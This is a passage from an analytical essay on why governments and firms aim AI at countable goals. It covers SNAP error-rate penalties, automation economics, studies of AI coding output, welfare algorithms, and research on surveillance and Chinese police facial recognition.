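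Staff could phone the student, ask about the rent, and correct the amount without removing anybody. They could also demand a signed letter from the landlord and close the case when it does not arrive. Both actions lower the state's rate, but the phone call takes longer. Federal rules leave states little room to restrict eligibility directly, so Bergh and Rosenbaum expect states that want fewer recipients to rely on paperwork.

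The student would not always gain from the phone call, either. Underpayments made up only about an eighth of the dollar value of payment errors nationally in 2025, so most corrections reduce what a household gets. Still, an overpaid household usually has to pay the money back, even when the state made the mistake. Rachidi (2026) defends the cost share in *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, arguing that improper payments harm low-income households most.

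The formula also has an odd feature with the opposite effect. An underpayment raises the rate more than an equal overpayment does, because it shrinks the total benefits in the denominator while an overpayment enlarges them. In a state with a 10% rate, a $100 underpayment raises the rate as much as a $122 overpayment. A state that overpaid every eligible household by $58 would have a lower rate than one that paid each of them correctly. It is illegal for states to do this on purpose, and Corinth doubts that Congress knows about the quirk. He suggests dividing by the benefits that households should have received, which would remove it.

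### What states have done with AI

State agencies and budget offices agreed early on that cutting the error rate came first, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Washington state's social services department asked for $1.7 million for staff to work on errors and called the team a critical investment in program integrity. Utah's legislative office found that a rise of only 0.26 percentage points in the error rate could cost the state $20 million a year. An official who wants to buy a case-flagging tool can now cite a figure like that in the business case.

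The most direct evidence is a survey by APHSA, the national association of human services agencies, and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. They sent it to all 50 state SNAP agencies in May and June 2026, and 39 replied, one only in part.

| What states reported | Share | Number of states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors | 82% | 32 of 39 |
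| Already using tools that flag high-risk cases for review | 41% | 16 of 39 |
| Already using predictive analytics to identify high-risk cases | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| Putting less focus on paying benefits on time | 40% | 15 of 38 |
| Pausing other improvements to their systems | 37% | 14 of 38 |

The two rows about high-risk cases come from different questions, which probably explains why the numbers differ. The bottom two rows match what the two-task model predicts when tasks compete. Late benefits hurt eligible people, and the paused projects may have included some of the upgrades that would have made it easier to achieve both accuracy and access.

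The survey is weaker evidence about AI than the 82% suggests. That figure includes states that are only considering AI, and it counts ordinary automation along with AI. The questions concerned payment accuracy, so states had nowhere to report using AI to translate letters or answer applicants' questions, though just over half were updating their websites and systems for applicants, which could well include some AI. There is no earlier survey to compare it with, and some states may have flagged risky cases before the law passed.

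News reports connect particular purchases to the cost share more firmly. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia as states that have invested in AI to analyse cases and flag possible problems. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Florida's lawmakers put money for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) traces the Florida plan to the new cost share. Florida had a particular reason to hurry. Its error rate fell from 15.13% in 2024 to 12.97% in 2025, so it lost the delay but still faced the top share, and it could owe about $900 million a year.

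Another change in the same law would give states a reason to automate even if nobody counted errors. Since October 2026 the federal government has paid 25% of the cost of running SNAP, down from 50%, so an hour of a caseworker's time costs the state 50% more. But states' survey answers about what they want the tools to do suggest that the error rate matters a lot.

Congress may soon change the incentive. Nine associations of state and local governments signed the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026), which asks for a delay. The farm bill text committee leaders released on 6 December 2026 would put off the cost share until fiscal 2030, according to *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown* (Cameron, 2026). The bill has not passed, and some Republicans dislike its SNAP provisions. Some states want the extra time to work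 on their technology. In Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026), Urban Institute researcher Elaine Waxman says that many states run SNAP on decades-old computer systems and that new tools also need federal permission.

A delay would probably not reduce the pressure much. Under the current law, shares for 2030 depend on error rates for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Unless the bill also changes which year counts, states would still have a strong reason to buy tools now that cut errors. A better test of the theory would be for Congress to tie money to wrongful denials as well, and to see whether states start buying tools to find them. States already review a sample of refused and closed cases for the separate measure, so they have records that could be used to train a model.

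### Did states with more at stake lose more people?

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. If states were refusing eligible people to protect their error rates, one might expect the biggest falls in the states with the most money at stake. Corinth tested this using the law's transition rules, which gave states very different incentives to cut errors in fiscal 2026.

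States with error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the strongest reason to lower them, because their 2026 rate could set what they pay in both 2028 and 2029. States below 6% already owed nothing for 2028. States above 13.33% could postpone payment by staying above that rate, so a modest improvement would have cost them money. Corinth grouped states by their 2024 rates, the latest that officials could have known for most of the period.

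| Error rate in 2024 | States (including the District of Columbia) | Reason to cut errors in 2026 | Average change in households on SNAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 6% | 8 | Weak | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | Strong | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | None | −7.2% |

The states with a strong reason to cut errors did lose more households, but a good part of the gap came from Arizona, where the number halved. Without Arizona, their average fall was 9.0%. Corinth then compared the groups month by month, allowing for fixed differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country at once. The remaining differences were small and not statistically significant. When he gave larger states more weight, the gap disappeared, and if anything the states with no reason to cut errors had the largest falls.

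This is good evidence against the idea that each state cut its rolls in proportion to the money at stake, but much weaker evidence against the broader claim that the cost share made states harsher. The method removes any change common to all states, so a general tightening would not show up. The groups also differ only for the first two years. After that, every state faces the same scale, so a state that plans ahead would act now whatever its group. Georgia's rate was above 13.33% in both 2024 and 2025, yet it now makes most households prove their eligibility twice as often, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum.

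Corinth's own condition points to another limit of the study. A state that wants a lower rate gains by enrolling households with simple finances and losing households with complicated ones. If it did both, total enrollment might barely change while the student and the parent with changing shifts lost their food benefits. Researchers could detect this only if they knew what kinds of households left and whether they were still eligible. The study also has no data on AI, so we cannot tell from it whether states with flagging tools lost more people than states without them.

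Critics say the losses are too large and too broad for the law's stated targets to explain. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people, including at least 1.5 million children in the 19 states with data. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the new requirements to reduce participation by roughly 2.4 million people in an average month. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) also reports that many children, older people and people with disabilities are losing benefits although the law's eligibility limits did not target them.

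Arizona is the strongest case for this view. The state set a goal of getting below 6%, demanded more documents, and checked incomes more often. For a time it apparently refused applicants who could not prove who lived with them, even when nothing cast doubt on their answers. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* finds that between July and November 2025 the number of children on SNAP in Arizona fell by 26.3% and the number of adults by 24.5%. The tougher work rules apply to adults, so they should have reduced enrollment more among adults than among children.

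Arizona's paperwork almost certainly caused eligible families to lose benefits. It is less clear how much of that loss came from the error penalty, because the state had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and a 43-day government shutdown disrupted the programme everywhere. Critics have not separated the national effect of the cost share from that of the other new rules, and Corinth's result makes a large effect on total numbers somewhat less likely. Neither side's evidence shows that AI has removed anyone. The worry is that a state that now sends demanding letters to everyone could later send them only to the households that a model ranks as most likely to raise its error rate.

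### The money nobody claims

An agency that looked for unclaimed benefits as hard as it looks for overpayments might find a lot of them. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, an article from the Beeck Center, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the federal benefits that eligible Americans forgo at more than $140 billion a year, and contrasts this with the government's interest in using AI to find fraud. The article does not explain who calculated the figure, which programmes it covers or what year it describes, so it is best taken as a rough claim that the sum is large.

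SNAP's payment errors, including underpayments, came to about $10 billion in 2025. Comparing that with the $140 billion in unclaimed benefits is unfair because SNAP is one programme and the larger figure appears to cover many. The error figure is also more reliable. Auditors calculate the error rate from a random sample of real cases, while anyone who estimates unclaimed benefits has to guess who would qualify among people whose incomes no agency has checked. This partly explains where AI is used, because Congress can attach a penalty to an audited number but would have trouble attaching one to a guess.

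When service work is easy to count, though, institutions seem to use AI for it too. The Beeck Center describes a Wisconsin department that used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and others need to work. The department issued 35% more licences over 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, worth an estimated $54 million in extra wages. The article does not separate the effect of AI from other changes at the department. But managers at a licensing office already watch how many licences it issues and how long people wait, so using AI to improve the service could also improve those numbers.

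The theory therefore explains well how states respond to the measures they face, but not how those measures are chosen. SNAP had two official measures of error in 2025, one for paying people wrongly and one for refusing them wrongly, and Congress tied billions of dollars only to the first. Members may have chosen the payment error rate because it was familiar and already in use, or because they wanted to spend less on food aid and expected states to help.

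## Why companies often choose uses that cut costs

Companies mostly choose their own measures of success, and they watch money most closely. Several economists argue that this leads companies to use AI mainly to do existing work with fewer people, and to neglect improving products and creating new kinds of work. The theory behind this argument is strong, but recent surveys of firms only partly support it.

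### Automation and new tasks

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a company gives either to people or to machines, including software. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Workers' total pay depends on two things:

total pay = value of output × labour's share of that value

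Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which affects total pay in two opposite ways. Labour's share of income falls because people do fewer of the tasks (the displacement effect). Output rises because the machines are cheaper, and the extra income raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Total pay falls if the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect.

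Companies can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. This raises both output and labour's share (the reinstatement effect), so total pay rises too. In American farming, labour's share of income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work. But demand for labour grew overall as industry expanded and created new jobs, and labour's share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

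Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this balance has since shifted against workers. The table leaves out two smaller effects, so its columns do not add up exactly.

| Yearly effect on total pay per person in the US | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth in total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

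They inferred displacement from industry accounts instead of observing it. When labour's share of an industry's income fell by more than changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, they attributed the rest of the fall to automation. The method assumes competitive markets, so if employers gained more power to hold down pay, some of the resulting fall in labour's share would be counted as displacement.

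### A $19 machine and a $5 machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, that replace people but are barely cheaper or better. Suppose a company pays a worker $20 for each customer problem she solves, and a machine can do it equally well for $19. The company saves $1 each time, so it buys the machine, and the worker loses $20. If the machine costs $5 per problem, the worker still loses $20, but the company saves $15. That money can go into lower prices, new projects or profits, and much of it will eventually pay for other people's work.

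In the simplest version of the model, people spend a fixed share of their income on each task, and the total amounts of labour and capital do not change. If workers receive 60% of all income and machines take over tasks that account for 1% of spending, labour's share falls to 59%, which alone would cut total pay by about 1.7%. Output rises by 1% × ln(old cost ÷ new cost), where the costs are those of doing the automated tasks.

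| Cost of the machine per task | Saving per task | Change in output | Change in workers' total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $19 | $1 | +0.05% | −1.6% |
| $5 | $15 | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| $2 | $18 | +2.3% | +0.6% |

The $5 machine adds 27 times as much output as the $19 machine. Workers as a group still lose slightly at $5, and they gain only if the machine costs less than about $3.70. The company buys the machine in all three cases because it compares only its own costs.

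If the worker could immediately find another job that pays $20, even the $19 machine would be a small gain for society. So the argument that companies automate too much holds only if a company's costs differ from the costs to society, for reasons such as slow rehiring or taxes.

### Taxes on workers and on software

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. Its tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of the decline came from more generous rules for deducting the cost of equipment as it loses value.

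This can change a company's choice. In an invented example, a worker will do a task if she takes home $15. A machine can do it for $18, of which $15 covers wear and running costs and $3 is the return its owner needs. The tax on the machine applies only to the $3.

| | Worker | Machine | Cheaper option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost before tax | $15.00 | $18.00 | Worker |
| Cost to the company with labour taxed at 25.5% and software at 5% | $20.13 | $18.16 | Machine |
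| Cost to the company with labour taxed at 18.22% and software at 26.65% | $18.34 | $19.09 | Worker |

At American tax rates, the company saves about $2 by choosing the machine, even though the machine uses $3 more of real resources. The government loses about $5 in tax on each task. The last row uses the tax rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate would be best. They estimate that moving to those rates from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02% and overall welfare by the equivalent of a 0.38% rise in consumption.

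If the government could not change the existing taxes, they would add a 10.15% tax on automation. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. They would not buy the $19 machine, which saves 5%, but would still buy the $5 one.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of self-checkout machines to object that this reasoning omits the useful work cashiers can do once they no longer run the tills. The objection is good if most cashiers soon find such work, but weak if many of them spend months unemployed or end up in worse jobs.

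### The Turing Trap

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a broader version of the argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He contrasts automation, which copies what people already do, with augmentation, which helps people do things they could not do before. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human.

Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, managers and policymakers all favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Labour is the biggest item in almost every company's budget, and managers often find it easier to cut costs inside the company than to win new customers. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. Brynjolfsson calls the result a trap because workers lose bargaining power when companies no longer need them, and so have little chance of changing the arrangement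 later.

Brynjolfsson's best example is the bookshop. Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. Instead, Amazon gave customers a far larger choice of books, with reviews, and let them order from home at any hour. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the economic value people have created since ancient times came from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones.

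In his 2022 essay, Brynjolfsson thought that companies would struggle to automate whole jobs. He cited his own earlier research, which found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do every task. AI is much more capable now, so replacing people is more realistic than it was then, and the temptation he described is probably stronger.

### Why savings win business cases

Suppose a company can afford only one of two AI projects, each costing $1 million. One would replace some of its phone staff. The other would help the staff solve harder problems, so that more customers stay.

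| Project | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Total gain | Time to recover the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace phone staff | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $2.4 million | 15 months |
| Improve the service | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.5 million | Just over 2 years |

A company that wants its money back within 18 months will use AI to replace call centre staff, although using it to improve service would earn more. The savings also appear in a single budget line, payroll, and the manager who proposes the cut can largely deliver it herself. The gains from better service are spread across renewals, sales and fewer refunds, and other departments may claim credit for them. A finance chief who cautiously halves these uncertain gains will value the project at only $1.75 million.

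As in the two-task model, and probably in hospital billing, effort goes to the work that somebody counts.

Some evidence suggests that the wider gains come late. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives thought that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staff numbers implied a rise of only 0.6%. They expected this implied rise to reach 1.8% in 2026. Either revenue takes about a year to catch up with better work, or the executives were too optimistic in both their estimate for 2025 and their forecast for 2026.

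New kinds of jobs can take much longer to develop than cost savings. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of American labour in 1990. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. Gains that slow would not fit in a three-year business case, and most of them would go to other companies.

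### What firms aim AI at

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to score their reasons for investing in AI from 0 (not a reason) to 4 (extremely important). Cutting labour costs did not rank near the top.

| Reason for investing in AI | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Improve production efficiency | 2.9 |
| Improve labour productivity | 2.7 |
| Improve decisions and management | 2.7 |
| Reduce labour costs | 2.0 |
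| Reduce other costs | 1.8 |

This counts against the claim that companies mainly want AI to replace people. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because "efficiency" can mean making more with the same staff or making the same amount with fewer, and because executives may rather talk about efficiency than job cuts.

Half of the companies wrote that AI would replace no roles, while 44% expected it to replace some. Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers imply that AI would cut American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%. Large companies expected to lose jobs and small ones expected to add a few.

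Companies that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers reported larger gains in revenue per worker. Those that invested to cut labour costs did not reliably report such gains, although cost cutting mattered somewhat more at large firms. If these links are causal, many companies that look for savings first are making a poor choice even for themselves. But the links may not be causal, since an executive who is enthusiastic about AI might both choose more ambitious uses and report good results.

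Official statistics also show more assistance than replacement. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special set of AI questions in a US Census Bureau survey. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. About 18% of firms used AI, most often for sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two-thirds of the users had AI only assist with tasks, and 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it.

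According to Ron Jarmin's slides, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, about one in four firms use AI to replace some worker tasks, presumably counting only firms that use AI. Most firms that replace tasks replace only a few.

These figures may partly reflect how little most firms use AI so far, since 57% of firms that use it do so in three or fewer business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts. Large firms are the most likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Counting firms equally therefore understates the effect of choices made at large companies, where cost cutting matters more.

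Companies' stated reasons for using AI also don't always predict the results. TechInformed reports that a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries and found no consistent match.

### Two studies of programmers

Software companies were early and heavy users of AI, so they provide the best evidence of what happens when a company asks for more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The chief measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that colleagues have approved.

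The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month. They estimated that adopting AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all the developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

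The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number that added features roughly doubled, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company filled the gap with automated review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though this measure would miss many slower problems. The study did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

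Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

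| What they counted | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

They explain the drop with a "weak link" model, in which fast code writing does not help much if people still have to review, combine and release the code at their old speed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. A simplified version with equal weights gives

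output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 while human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. A company that measures code will therefore see a large gain well before its customers see much difference. It could respond by hiring more reviewers or decide that it needs fewer programmers, and neither study shows which response is more common.

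### Do customers and workers gain?

Defenders of cost cutting reply that competition passes the savings on to customers. How much customers gain depends on the size of the saving. If every company buys the $19 machine, competition can lower the price by at most $1, but with the $5 machine it can lower the price by up to $15. Prices should also fall faster when rivals can get the same tool. Baslandze and colleagues found that large firms planned to spend 54% of their AI budgets, and small firms 65%, on subscriptions, services and training. A company that rents a model its competitors can also rent will struggle to keep the savings for itself.

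Direct evidence on prices is scarce. The executives estimated AI's effect on eleven outcomes, but not on the prices customers pay. Baslandze and colleagues also warn that their revenue-based productivity measure can include higher profit margins. Some of the reported gains could therefore come from customers paying more. The Census Bureau's survey asks firms about both AI and prices, so researchers could compare price changes at firms that use AI and firms that don't.

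In software, customers' gains look small so far. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones.

The evidence is better for the other reply, that much AI assists workers. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Alex Imas describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among the less experienced. The best agents barely got faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customer support is also a standard example of so-so automation, so AI can either assist or replace workers in the same job, depending on what the employer buys.

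Higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. The executives expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% in 2026 but lower labour cost per worker by about 0.3%. Part of that fall could come from a change in who companies employ, and the estimate is rough because executives chose from broad ranges. Still, they did not expect to share much of the gain with their staff that year.

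## The view that AI serves those in power

An executive who uses AI to cut staff is deciding whose interests count, and the staff rarely get a say. Economists tend to explain such decisions by prices, taxes and measures, while other writers explain them by power. These writers argue that people who control budgets use AI to control others, starting with those too poor or too unpopular to stop them.

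The best evidence for this view comes from China, where police forces buy more facial recognition after protests. The evidence from American welfare offices and immigration agencies is weaker, because money and official duties could explain most of what those agencies do.

### The digital poorhouse

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes this case about welfare in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In a passage quoted in Rebecca Tushnet's review for the online law journal Jotwell, Eubanks argues that agencies try out new tools on poor people because welfare programmes are "low rights environments", where few people expect officials to be open or accountable. She expects the tools to reach everyone else eventually.

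Eubanks's argument is partly historical, as she explained in the interview *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (Adler-Bell, 2018). Between 1968 and 1970, American welfare claimants won Supreme Court cases that gave them a right to fair procedures and stopped caseworkers from raiding women's homes to look for men. From about 1971, agencies brought in computers to detect fraud and tighten eligibility. Eubanks calls this a backlash, and says technology let politicians restrict welfare without having to argue publicly for the restrictions.

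Around 1973, almost half of Americans below the poverty line received cash assistance. A decade later 30% did, and by 2018 the figure was under 10%. The timing fits her account, but it does not show that computers caused the fall. In 1996, for example, Congress replaced the main cash programme with one that has time limits and work requirements, which would have reduced the share receiving aid whatever technology was used.

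Eubanks studied three modern systems and arranged them so that the officials' intentions get better from one to the next.

- Indiana hired IBM to automate decisions about health coverage and replace most caseworkers. The system treated any mistake, including its own, as a deliberate refusal to cooperate. Thousands of people wrongly lost or failed to get coverage.
- Los Angeles ranked homeless people by need so that scarce housing would go to the most vulnerable. Eubanks describes the staff as well-meaning and hard-working, but there were only 10 beds for every 100 people who needed one.
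- Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used a model to estimate the risk to a child when somebody called its child abuse hotline. The county involved residents in the design and published how the model worked. Eubanks still considers it one of the most dangerous systems she has seen.

Eubanks worries about Allegheny County's model because nobody can measure child abuse directly, so the model predicts whether people will report a family again and whether officials will remove a child. About a quarter of its variables record the use of public benefits such as food stamps. Parents who pay privately for addiction treatment leave no such record, so the model has much less data on them. The county's head of data analytics told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor." Eubanks doubts that officials would accept such a flaw in a system aimed at any other group.

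So the view does not depend on officials having bad motives, which makes it harder to dismiss but also harder to test. The county has records on poor families because those families use its services, and any model built from those records would focus on them, whether or not anybody wanted control. AI in a welfare office will mostly affect poor people because they are the ones who go there. The Los Angeles system was also used to provide services, and one person Eubanks interviewed found it a godsend.

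Eubanks asks designers to consider whether a tool gives poor people more control over their own lives, and whether people who aren't poor would tolerate it being used on them. Tushnet thinks the second test is too easy to pass. Airport security, for example, subjects people of all incomes to intrusive checks, though wealthier travellers can pay to avoid some of them. She suggests looking for systems that the rich can buy their way out of.

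The strongest part of the Los Angeles case concerns legal rights more than software. Courts barred the police from destroying homeless people's belongings or stopping them from sleeping in public. Tents then went up where people with money and influence could see them, and Eubanks argues that this did more than better data to get the city to act. If she is right, officials responded when poor people gained rights, even though no one had changed what the officials were measured on. But this is one city, and other pressures may have contributed.

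### What computer-vision researchers work on

Some researchers trace the problem to the science behind the tools. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. They argue that people in power do the watching and that companies design most surveillance technology for the institutions that pay for it, so the welfare of the people being watched is an afterthought, if anyone considers it at all. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, said in a Trinity College Dublin announcement that institutions often use the resulting tools to "access, monetise, coerce, and control" people at the margins of society.

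The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They closely read 100 papers from 2010 to 2020, along with one patent citing each paper, and recorded the most personal kind of data each document's technology extracts.

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
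| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal information, such as tastes or location | 1% | 5% |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents. However, in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimate that only 5.5% of computer-vision research is on surveillance. They used software to identify each paper's research tasks from its title and abstract, and found about 14,000 surveillance papers among roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers published in English between 2015 and 2019.

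Most of the gap comes from how the two teams defined surveillance. CSET counted six tasks: recognising faces, identifying the same person in different footage, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face scanner. It deliberately left out general-purpose tasks, which appeared in about half of the 2019 papers. These invented examples show how the two definitions differ.

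| Topic of the paper | Counted by Kalluri and colleagues | Counted by Acharya and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching a face to a database of photos | Yes | Yes |
| Counting the people in a crowd | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting all kinds of objects, with pedestrians among the examples | Yes | No |
| Identifying the furniture in a photo of an office | Yes | No |
| Sharpening blurred photos | Only if the paper's examples involve people or their surroundings | No |

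The samples also differ. CSET counted papers from the whole field, while Kalluri and colleagues read only papers that patents cite. They also examined the images in those papers, which they argue is necessary because authors often use the word "objects" for people. One paper never mentioned humans in its main text, but tiny print in a figure showed that its categories included "person sitting".

The CSET figure is the better estimate of how much research is specifically about watching people, though it is probably too low because it leaves out general video surveillance. The 90% figure is closer to the share of patented research that someone could use to watch people. Neither figure shows who uses the technology. For example, software that detects pedestrians can help a car avoid them or help the police follow them.

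Kalluri and colleagues also found that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Most of this growth came from a 3.5-fold rise in the number of papers cited in patents of any kind. The share of those papers cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% to 79%. But the researchers counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any word from a list that included "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "recommend". They checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but a patent for an online shopping tool could still easily qualify.

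A smaller finding fits the power view better. The researchers looked for technologies that keep all data under the control of the person it describes, and found none among the 200 documents. This is suggestive, but papers rarely discuss where data goes.

### Chinese police and facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested the power view directly in China using three kinds of records. From a database of world news, they took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, made up of protests, demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They searched almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. They used official registrations of new software to see what the firms went on to make.

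In one of the contracts, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, AI purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded later. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff. This suggests that they used the AI they bought, though it may also have saved them money.

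### Using the weather to test cause and effect

A link between unrest and purchases could be misleading. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for police equipment. The economists therefore looked for unrest that happened partly by chance, because of the weather.

The economists started with 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility. An algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, because thunder makes little difference when nobody planned to protest. They then added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and checked whether police bought more AI afterwards.

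The main estimate was 0.38 standard deviations, almost twice the estimate from the simple comparison. But the method splits the data at random, and the median across 100 different splits was 0.24, so the smaller number is safer to use. The result held when the economists allowed for differences in local income and government revenue.

They then used the weather again to ask whether the technology reduces unrest. They could not simply compare places with and without it, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, they asked whether the same protest-friendly weather leads to less unrest where police already have more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, and leaving out terms that do not affect this comparison, their estimate is

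unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × police AI

Here "weather" means the unrest that the weather model predicts, and "police AI" means how much AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, compared with the average.

| Police AI | Extra unrest from one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.46 |

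Each step up in police AI removed a quarter of the weather's original effect. When police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras without AI did not reduce it.

Martin Beraja, one of the economists, says in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) that the result suggests the technology is effective in chilling unrest. That is plausible, but the weather design has important limits.

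Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, are not random. A prefecture that buys a lot may also recruit more informants or detain more activists, either of which could make people less likely to protest. The economists checked several alternatives. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, and neither did past unrest or local politicians' chances of promotion. Allowing for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they cannot rule out an unrecorded crackdown. The main estimate of the reduction is also only weakly statistically significant, though it becomes somewhat stronger when the economists allow for differences in population.

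The design also cannot show how the technology reduces unrest. People may stay at home because they fear being identified, or the police may detain organisers in advance. The design measures only unrest that responds to the weather, so it provides little evidence about protests over a serious grievance that would go ahead in any weather. The unrest data come from news reports, which the Chinese state can censor. The economists found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, so censorship probably does not explain the pattern.

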